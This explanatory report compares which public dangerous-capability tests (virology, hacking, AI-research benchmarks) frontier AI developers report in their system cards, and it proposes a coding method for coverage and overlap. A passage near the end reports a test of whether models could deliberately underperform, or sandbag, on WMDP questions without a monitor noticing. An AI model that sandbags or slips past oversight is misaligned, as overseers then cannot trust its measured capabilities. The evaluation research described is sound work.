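# Which public dangerous-capability tests each frontier developer reports and which it omits

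## System cards and dangerous-capability tests

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model for safety. Some companies call it a model card or a safety report. The developer's own staff write it, often with passages on work by outside testers. The card gives the company's own account of the evidence it used to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

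OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published system cards for their most capable, or "frontier", models. The developers test for much the same dangers, but they don't all report the same tests, and a test in one company's card may be missing from the card for its next model. A reader who wants to know which of two models is better at hacking may find no test common to both cards. Perhaps the developers publish the results that suit them, a practice known as selective reporting, but there are also more mundane explanations. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the tests are for.

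### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, not whether it would refuse. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies and lists the three dangers they most often cover: help with biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. Some policies also cover autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and keeps itself running.

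In a biology test, the model might read about a harmless laboratory procedure that keeps failing and choose which of four changes would fix it. The question contains nothing secret, but testers use it because a would-be attacker without training lacks this troubleshooting skill. In a typical cyber test, the testers hide a line of text on a server that has a security flaw, and the model must find the flaw, break in and return the text. To test autonomy and AI research, they might give the model a slow program for training a small neural network and a few hours on a computer to speed it up, then measure how much faster the program runs.

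### Capability thresholds

A score on such a test matters because of what the developer has promised to do in response. A developer's safety policy may set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of them, including all five named above, had set capability thresholds.

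OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through laboratory equipment without a human. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans a release.

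A test result can therefore create expensive, time-consuming work for a company. If the evidence places a model below High, the company can release it with ordinary protections. Otherwise, the company has to build and check defences against misuse and tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, reports that models in early 2026 crossed thresholds that their makers judged too consequential for release without robust restriction. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

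The other policies follow the same pattern in different words. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, set a threshold at models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and the one for these weapons depends on how much extra harm attackers with low to medium resources could be expected to do. Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable any of its listed catastrophic scenarios.

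None of these definitions is a percentage on a test. A model's score of 80% on troubleshooting questions does not show whether a novice with the model could make a weapon. Staff have to judge, and they can weigh one test heavily and ignore another. METR observed that xAI's policy, unlike most others, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links breaching a threshold to a deployment decision, so the numbers are not binding in practice.

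Policies also cover different fields, and this alone could leave gaps in a system card. In METR's comparison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had thresholds for AI research. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. A company with no threshold for AI research has little internal reason to test for it. Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had added provisions on loss of control by July 2026. It still found no data on AI research from xAI.

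### Public tests and the alternatives

Developers gather evidence in several ways, sometimes for a single system card. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials with novices, measuring how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology questions.

LAB-Bench is a public test because its design is published and more than one developer can run it. A test still counts as public if its makers withhold some questions to stop models from memorising them. A private substitute measures the same ability with material that only the developer or its contractor can use. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model freely, as an attacker might, and assess its help. An uplift trial usually gives one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compares how well each group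 does at a task.

Only public tests let an outsider compare developers. If one company reports 70% on its own biology questions and another reports 60% on a different private set, the second set may be harder, and readers can't check. Red-teamers differ in skill and in what they consider impressive. Uplift trials differ in their participants, their tasks and the time allowed, and if two companies agreed on all of these, they would in effect have created a very expensive public test.

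Developers' scores on the same test are fairly comparable only if they ran it under similar conditions. A model scores higher with better tools, more attempts or a more careful prompt. Drawing out its best performance is called elicitation. METR found commitments to full elicitation in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not in xAI's.

Developers have respectable reasons to prefer other methods to public tests. Public questions leak into training data, and questions close to real weapons work are unsafe to publish. OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a novice can do with the model's help, which a trial with novices measures far more directly than a multiple-choice quiz. A company that replaces a public quiz with a trial may learn more about its model, but outsiders are less able to compare models.

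Public tests also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Three models that score 96%, 97% and 98% may differ only in how they handle a few badly written questions. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI systems increasingly saturated capability benchmarks in general in the first half of 2026.

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, provided the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. A near-perfect score shows only that the model can do easy tasks. Its ability could still be well below the threshold or far above it. Once a developer's models saturate a test, the developer can no longer use the result to argue that they are safe, so it has an ordinary scientific reason to switch to a harder test. It may also welcome the chance to stop reporting an alarming score.

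### The double incentive

Developers have conflicting incentives when they report dangerous-capability scores. A high score weakens the claim that a model is safe to release, but it also advertises skills that customers want. A security firm would pay for a model that can break into a test server, and a drug company could use one that fixes failing laboratory procedures. A low score supports the safety claim but makes the model look less capable than a rival's to customers and investors.

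A developer may therefore have reason to hide a high score or a low one. In medicine, researchers usually suspect that missing trials made a drug look bad. A missing capability score is harder to interpret because it could be embarrassingly high, embarrassingly low, or unremarkable.

Which of the two motives is stronger should depend on the test and the timing. High scores on AI research or general hacking have obvious commercial value, whereas few customers would choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous viruses. A company has the most to lose from a high score when it wants to keep its model below a threshold. Once it has declared the threshold crossed and put the safeguards in place, another high score does it little harm. This reasoning from motive shows where to look for selective reporting, but it is not evidence that any developer has engaged in it.

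### What the law requires

Until 2026 no American state required developers to publish any of this. California, New York and Illinois have now passed very similar laws. The California text used here is AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI legislation. The other two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code on how to comply with it, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.

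| Law or code | Applies from | What the developer must report | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | AGORA |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The same summaries | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and yearly audits from January 1, 2028 | The same summaries, in machine-readable form | Illinois General Assembly |
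| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones | For signatories of the Code, a Model Report to the EU's AI Office | European Commission |

None of the three state laws names a particular test or requires a developer to publish all its results. California's law defines a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When such a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its own safety framework, and of their results. It can do this in a system card. The developer writes the framework, and the requirement does not cover public tests that it never ran or ran outside the framework. The law encourages, but expressly does not require, disclosure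 in line with the industry's best practice.

In the preamble to SB 53, California's lawmakers said that not all developers report consistently and sufficiently, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They made reporting mandatory but left the companies to standardise it.

Under the law, developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Leaving out a public test would not break that rule on its own, but a summary that quoted three reassuring results and left out a fourth, alarming one might arguably do so.

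New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Act authorizes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to consider further publication requirements, so the office could one day ask for specific tests.

Illinois goes further by requiring an independent auditor to review each large developer's compliance every year, with access to the unredacted documents. The developer must publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer followed its own framework, so the auditor could also miss a test that the framework doesn't mention. The starting date for the published summaries is less clear than the table suggests, because the clause requiring them gives no date. McDermott's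 *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note written before the governor signed the law, gives January 1, 2028 as the starting date for transparency reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and the audits under that date.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2, 2025. Signatories of the Code commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code lists question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as example methods but does not name any specific test. Before placing a model on the market, signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report that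 describes the results of their risk analysis. They have to publish only a summarised version, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed, but it is still bound by the EU AI Act and has to prove its compliance another way.

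## How to turn system cards into a comparable table

No law specifies which tests developers must publish, so anyone who wants to compare developers has to compare their system cards. A simple table has a row for each public test and a column for each model, and each cell records what one developer reported about one test. The rules for filling in the cells have to be set before counting, because two careful people with the same cards can otherwise reach very different totals. A developer may report a score on only part of a test, on a version with easier answers, or in a separate document that only one of the two people opens.

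### Models, documents and tests

The first step is to choose which models to compare. Developers release several a year, in various sizes and modes, and the fairest choice is usually each company's most capable public model on a fixed date. These models may still differ in age. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared xAI's Grok 4.1, whose card dates from November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. Developers had fewer tests to choose from when they wrote older cards, so each column in the table needs a release date.

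The next step is to decide which documents count, since a developer may spread its results over a system card, an appendix, a launch post and a separate risk report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives credit only for what appears in a single document, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. That is reasonable to ask of a developer, but in a table of omissions it would lead the coder to mark a test as missing when the company had published the score elsewhere. It is better to accept every document the developer published for the release and to note in each cell which one contains the score.

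Drawing on more documents can lead to scores being listed under the wrong model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Institute combined that model's card with a longer report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Scores for Gemini 3 Pro belong in that model's own column, even if Google DeepMind relied on them when releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Cards also change after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and the card's change log has entries for September 9, 22 and 29. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It also added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Someone who used the card on September 10 would have copied the wrong HealthBench scores and found no results for Sol or Luna. HealthBench doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but a developer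 could correct a hacking score in the same way. The coder should save a copy of the card and record the version's date.

OpenAI also warns in the card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Each model's score should therefore come from its own card rather than its successor's.

The last thing to prepare is a list of the public tests that existed when each model came out. The simplest rule is to include a test if its makers published it before the model's release. This is a little unfair to a developer that released its model a week after a test appeared, so the list should show each test's publication date to let readers take the timing into account.

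### Coding the cells

Each cell then gets one of seven codes.

| Code | When it applies | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The developer gives a score for this model on the test in its published form | Counts as reported |
| Altered form | The developer gives a score, but on changed questions, a changed answer format or a subset | Counts in the broad total, not in the strict one |
| Private substitute only | The developer describes a test of the same ability that only it or its contractor can run | Counts as not reported |
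| Mentioned without a score | The developer names the public test but gives no result | Counts as not reported |
| Outside score only | The developer gives nothing, but someone else has published a result | Counts as not reported |
| Omitted | The test existed at release, and none of the codes above applies | Counts as not reported |
| Not yet available | The makers published the test after the model's release | Leaves the calculation |

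Several codes can fit one cell, for example when a developer runs its own hacking challenges and an outside group scores the same model on the public set. To keep the totals accurate, the coder first checks whether the test was available, then works down the table from the top, records the first code that fits and puts the others in a note. If a developer's own card includes a score measured by an outside tester, the score counts as reported, with the tester's name beside it.

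"Altered form" depends on developers disclosing their changes to a test. Under STREAM, they should state how many questions they used, how many the full test contains and how they chose the subset. They should also acknowledge and justify any departure from the test makers' recommended scoring method. If a card omits these details, the coder can't tell the standard form from an altered one and should flag the cell as doubtful.

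"Private substitute only" takes the most judgement, because someone has to decide whether two tests measure the same ability. A company's own hacking challenges are a fair substitute for a public set of hacking challenges, but a quiz on hacking terms is not. Other public tests don't count as substitutes, since each has its own row.

### Coverage and overlap

Two ratios summarise the finished grid. Coverage is the share of the available tests that a developer reported:

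coverage = tests reported ÷ tests available at release

Overlap compares two developers and ignores the tests that neither reported:

overlap = tests both report ÷ tests at least one of them reports

Statisticians call the second ratio, overlap, the Jaccard index. Unlike coverage, it shows how far two developers report the same tests. If each reports five of ten tests, both have 50% coverage. Their overlap is 100% if they report the same five and zero if they have none in common, in which case a reader can't compare the two models on any of the ten tests. If neither developer reports any tests, the divisor is zero and overlap is undefined.

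A developer with low coverage may still have tested its model thoroughly, because some tests, such as trials with human novices, don't count toward coverage. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, defined as automatically graded questions with closed-ended answers, made up about 40% of the biology evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Some of those benchmarks are not public, and some public tests are not benchmarks in this sense.

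### Five developers and three tests

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compiled a sheet of the safety tests in each company's documents. Three public tests from it illustrate the method. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols, Cybench is a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench consists of seven AI-research tasks. The codes below are based on the Institute's summaries, so each would still need checking against the system card. They exclude scores reported by outside parties.

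| Test | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta, Llama 4 | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Reported | Reported | Altered form (one answer per question) | Not yet available | Altered form (text only) |
| Cybench | Reported | Private substitute only | Private substitute only | Private substitute only | Reported |
| RE-Bench | Private substitute only | Private substitute only | Altered form (five of seven tasks) | Omitted | Omitted |

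If altered forms of the tests are included, four developers reported the VCT, two reported Cybench and one reported RE-Bench, which fills 7 of the 15 cells (47%). Without the altered forms, the VCT count falls to two, Cybench stays at two and RE-Bench falls to zero, so only 4 cells (27%) are filled.

Excluding altered tests lowers the count for two companies. Google DeepMind drops from two of the three tests to none, because it altered both tests it used, and xAI drops from two to one. Anthropic stays at two and OpenAI at one. Google DeepMind therefore ties with Anthropic if altered tests count, and with Meta if they don't.

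The overlap between developers changes even more between the broad and strict counts. In the broad count, six of the ten pairs among the five developers share at least one test, and Anthropic and xAI overlap completely, since both reported the VCT and Cybench and neither reported RE-Bench. In the strict count, only two pairs share a test. Anthropic and OpenAI share the VCT, and Anthropic and xAI share Cybench. The overlap between Anthropic and xAI falls from 100% to 50%, and between OpenAI and xAI from 50% to zero.

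Meta's cell for the VCT shows why release dates matter. Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, published its recommended method only after OpenAI had released o3 on April 16. Meta therefore can't fairly lose a point for omitting the test. Removing the cell raises total coverage to 7 of 14 in the broad count and 4 of 14 in the strict one. Meta still scores zero, but out of two instead of three.

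Seven other cells have no score on the public test. Two are plain omissions, and in the other five the company described a test of its own. In a yes-or-no table, OpenAI and xAI would have the same entry for RE-Bench, although OpenAI tested GPT-5 on debugging problems and code changes from its own research, and the Institute found no test of AI research for Grok 4. But a private substitute can also provide very little information. Meta described how it designed its cyber challenges, and the Institute's entry for Llama 4 contains no named test, threshold or scoring method.

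Even the strict count may be too high. The Institute lists OpenAI's virology test without stating the answer format, and OpenAI had used an easier format for o3 a few months earlier. If OpenAI used the easier format again for GPT-5, the strict count falls to 3. Anthropic's Cybench result is also uncertain, because the company used a subset of 35 challenges for the later Claude Opus 4.7. If it also used a subset for Sonnet 4.5, the strict count falls to 2.

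The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of codes. The Institute's sheet also covers the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, which Google DeepMind and xAI reported and the other three did not. If WMDP is added to the list, the broad coverage of Google DeepMind and xAI rises to three out of four, while Anthropic's falls to two out of four. Yet McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on WMDP's biology questions had levelled off well below 100%, a sign of saturation and of errors in the questions. Because the list is so short, adding this one questionable test puts xAI ahead of Anthropic. A longer list makes the ratios steadier, but whoever compiles it still has to justify including each test.

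### What an altered form can hide

Whether to count altered forms of a test depends on how the reader will use the table. A reader checking whether a company tested for an ability and disclosed the result can accept an altered form. Altered forms are far less useful for judging which of two models is better, and they can even give the wrong impression of a single company's progress, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

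OpenAI ran the VCT, which tests how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments, on o3 and its earlier model o1. It used a format in which the model picks the one correct answer from several, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which is much harder because the model has to identify every correct answer without knowing how many there are. In that format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement of about a quarter. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, which would explain why OpenAI's card shows no difference between the two models.

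Here the altered version of the test hid an increase in a dangerous ability at a company with a capability threshold for biology, but this is weak evidence of concealment. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote the card, and OpenAI stated which format it had used. OpenAI also clearly explained that it had made a different biology test, ProtocolQA, harder by replacing the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones. A company that wanted to make its model look harmless would not have explained that.

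The same example shows why scores from different formats should not share a row. A model that scores 59% in the single-answer format may be weaker than one that scores 44% in the recommended format, as is the case with o1 and o3. The table should print the format next to the score or leave the score out.

Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but couldn't judge how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from the published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six biology and chemistry tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the VCT because the experts took a harder format of the test than the model did.

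### Two coders and a right of reply

Reed and colleagues also offer the best available example of how to code the cards. They used STREAM to grade every chemical and biological benchmark in three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other. The criteria include whether the developer states the number of questions, gives a margin of error and identifies the exact model version. A test can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

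For most of the tests, two analysts independently applied the criteria, noted the passage that supported each judgement and wrote a short rationale. All three authors then met to discuss the disagreements, settling most by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent each company's safety team a summary of the judgements on its card and considered the objections before finalising the grades. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card because they ran short of time, but all three authors discussed it afterwards.

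Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one of the three cards, and the other seven were met by none. No developer printed a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated what result would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests were documented less completely than the combined total suggests. In OpenAI's card, ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and a set of long-form questions on biological threats met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in Anthropic's card met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

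The companies could have filled many of these gaps by adopting one another's reporting practices. On the VCT, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

These results cover one season, one field of risk and one kind of test. Reed and colleagues chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. They also accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. For this report, the larger limitation is that STREAM measures only how well developers describe the tests they include in the card. A developer that ran ten tests and published only the most flattering one, with perfect documentation, would score very well. A table of coverage is needed to find what developers leave out.

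The same procedure is easy to apply here. Coding a cell as reported or omitted takes less judgement than grading the description of a test, but coders may still disagree about whether a test is in its standard or an altered form, and about when to code a private substitute. Two people should code each column separately and record where they disagree. Sending the draft to the companies is especially useful because they can point to documents that both coders overlooked. If a company can't produce one, the entry "omitted" becomes more credible. A trial run also helps improve the definitions. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two cards with a draft of STREAM, then rewrote the criteria in response to their feedback.

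### Earlier comparisons

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to such a table. It covered eight companies in December 2025 and added a ninth, Mistral, in July 2026. The Institute's staff prepare a sheet on each company's tests, decisions and methods, and a panel of experts uses the sheets to give each company one grade for risk assessment. The panel members choose their own weights for the evidence, so readers can't work out from a C+ which tests a company ran. Each edition covers one model per company, which makes it hard to follow a test from one model to the next. The Institute also says it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

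The sheets vary in detail. In the July 2026 edition, the entry for GPT-5.5 lists individual biology tests and the number of questions in several of them. The entry for Meta's Muse Spark has only headings such as "Dual-Use Scientific Knowledge and Wet-Lab Debugging", drawn from 19 pages of Meta's report. Anyone who coded Meta from the sheet would probably mark the VCT as omitted, and might well be wrong. The sheets are good for finding the right pages in a card, but they can't replace reading those pages.

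AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives each company a percentage in several categories. In a copy from July 2025, Anthropic scored 35% for sharing information on risks, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28%, Google DeepMind 13% and Meta 0% (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Each percentage reflects one person's weighting of many actions, so two companies with the same figure may have published entirely different tests. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, Stein-Perlman also announced a companion site on the companies' dangerous-capability tests, which he called "approximately the only analysis" of them he knew of. According to the Institute, he last updated both sites in September 2025, so neither covers system cards from 2026.

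Other projects cover far more documents and so record less detail about each. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) records which categories of information appear in 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. A card gets credit for a category regardless of which tests the developer chose, so two cards could receive identical credit in the *Atlas* without having any tests in common.

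*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, its system flags missing details that another tester would need to repeat the run, measures how complete the documentation is, identifies whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and checks whether scores from different sources agree. It assigns no grades. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely check one source against another. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps, and the threshold does not account for random variation, but the figure is a reason not to fill an empty cell with someone else's score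 and treat it as the developer's own.

Reuel and colleagues collect published results, so they can show that a score lacks a temperature setting or a token limit, but they have no record to examine when a score was never published. An empty space in their database could mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, or preferred a private substitute, or that no contributor had entered the number yet. They acknowledge that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which creates gaps that are "extremely difficult to define". The seven codes are an attempt to define these gaps for a set of tests and models small enough that someone can still open every card.

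## Which biology tests each developer reports

Developers have only a few public biology tests to choose from. In June 2025 Epoch AI reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI companies and found that three public sources came up most often: the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The other options are BioLP-bench and several newer tests from SecureBio, the organisation behind the VCT. Some of these tests are much more informative about weapons risk than others, so how much a missing score matters depends on the test.

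### What the tests ask

The VCT measures whether a model can work out why a virology experiment failed or what to do next. According to OpenAI, PhD-level virologists, some of them still doctoral candidates, wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. If at least one statement is true, the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 15 with four statements and 1 in 1,023 with ten, compared with 1 in 4 on a question with four options and a single correct answer.

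SecureBio gave the VCT to 36 virologists, who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. The test can therefore still separate strong models, but it's hard to say how much higher scores can go, because no group of people has come close to full marks and some of the questions that models still miss may have disputable answers.

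FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote LAB-Bench to measure how useful an AI system would be as an assistant in ordinary biology research. Its questions are multiple-choice, and four of its subsets appear in system cards:

- ProtocolQA: the question writers plant an error in a published laboratory protocol and describe the failed result, and the model chooses the fix.
- SeqQA: the model answers questions about manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
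- Cloning Scenarios: the model works through the steps of a DNA cloning experiment.
- FigQA: the model interprets figures from research papers.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI considered LAB-Bench largely saturated. On most public biology benchmarks, models had gone from below the expert baseline in early 2023 to well above it.

WMDP has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was designed to help researchers develop ways to make a model "unlearn" hazardous information, by measuring what the model knows before and after. Epoch AI counted WMDP as largely saturated too. BioLP-bench is closer to ProtocolQA. The model reads a laboratory protocol with a planted mistake that would make the experiment fail, and has to find the mistake without a list of options.

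SecureBio's newer tests include a second version of the VCT, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Bio. SecureBio says the questions range from general biology to practical troubleshooting, and are either multiple-choice with several correct options or open-ended and graded against a rubric. The tests don't neatly fit the definition of a public test, because the published scores come from SecureBio's own assessments. But SecureBio has run them on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they allow comparisons between developers that a company's in-house test does not.

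### Refusals and the meaning of a score

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, which concerns help to novices. Two come from public sources. OpenAI compares the scores on three of the tests with the 80th percentile of a group of experts, and the score on the tacit knowledge test with the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Source | Questions and format | Expert score used as a warning level | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
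|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Public | 322, select all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | Public, altered | 108, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Private | 60, one answer from four | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Private | 156, short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer in the raw score. OpenAI therefore also publishes a score that counts every refusal as correct, as an upper limit on what the model could do. SecureBio instead removes the refused questions and calculates the percentage correct among the rest. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its raw score is 50%, OpenAI's adjusted score is 70%, and SecureBio's is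 62.5%.

A second OpenAI release suggests how much refusals can affect scores. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on October 30, 2026 to approved life-science organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On the test of tacit knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the time and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% of the time and scored 78.3%. If these scores appeared in two different companies' cards, the 15-point gap would look like a difference in knowledge.

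Counting refusals as correct brings the two much closer, at 90.0% for Astra and 85.0% for Rosalind, a difference of three questions out of 60. Rosalind answered more of the questions and got some of them wrong, which suggests that Astra's adjusted score is a little too high.

SecureBio's adjustment also has a weakness, because the corrected score may rest on few questions, probably the more harmless ones. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests, which could leave only a tenth of the questions to score. If a model card reports a biology score without the refusal rate, readers can't tell whether the model knows little or declined to answer.

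### The public tests, developer by developer

The table below uses the codes from the previous section. The OpenAI row comes from a 2026 card. The other rows come from 2025 cards and from what Epoch AI, the Future of Life Institute, and Reed and colleagues recorded from them. "Unconfirmed" means that the entry still needs to be checked against the card, not necessarily that the developer omitted the test.

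| Developer | Model and date | VCT | LAB-Bench subsets | WMDP | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Reported: 55.8% | ProtocolQA in altered form: 41.4%, open-ended. Other three omitted | Altered form, doubtful: 84.8% on 400 questions | Private substitute only |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Reported | All four reported | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
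| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Altered form: one answer per question | Unconfirmed | Reported | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Not yet available | Unconfirmed | Not reported | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Grok 4, 2025 | Altered form: text only | Unconfirmed | Reported | Unconfirmed |

The VCT comes closest to a common standard, with four of the five developers having reported it in some form. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body, and lists a score of 48% for that model. Two of the four developers altered the test, so readers can't use it to rank the four companies.

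OpenAI reports its WMDP score outside the card's biology section, so a coder who read only that section would have marked WMDP as omitted. OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions to test whether its models could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", without a monitoring system noticing. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol normally answered 84.8% correctly, and 68.9% when told to do badly. The card doesn't break the results down by subject, so it's unclear how many of the questions concerned biology.

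There are seven public tests if the LAB-Bench subsets are counted separately. On the strict count, OpenAI reported one of them, the VCT, so its coverage is 14%. The broad count adds ProtocolQA and WMDP, which raises coverage to 43%, or 29% if the WMDP result is excluded as too vague. Coverage is low for a card with such a long biology section, mostly because the section includes private tests, which these counts exclude.

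### OpenAI's private tests and its reasons

OpenAI says it chose its tests because it believes that one of the main obstacles for novices attempting a biological attack is a lack of practical laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and "tacit" knowledge, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down. All four tests for the High threshold measure these skills. SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios and FigQA measure other skills, which would explain why OpenAI omits them, though it doesn't say so. OpenAI does say that it tests chemistry less because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the biology results as indicators for both fields.

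TroubleshootingBench is the private test that most resembles a public one, as its task is much the same as in BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps if a protocol came from a publication. The protocols aren't online, so a model can't have memorised them. For each protocol, the scientists wrote three questions in which someone makes a realistic mistake and the experiment fails. Twelve other experts took the test to provide the baseline.

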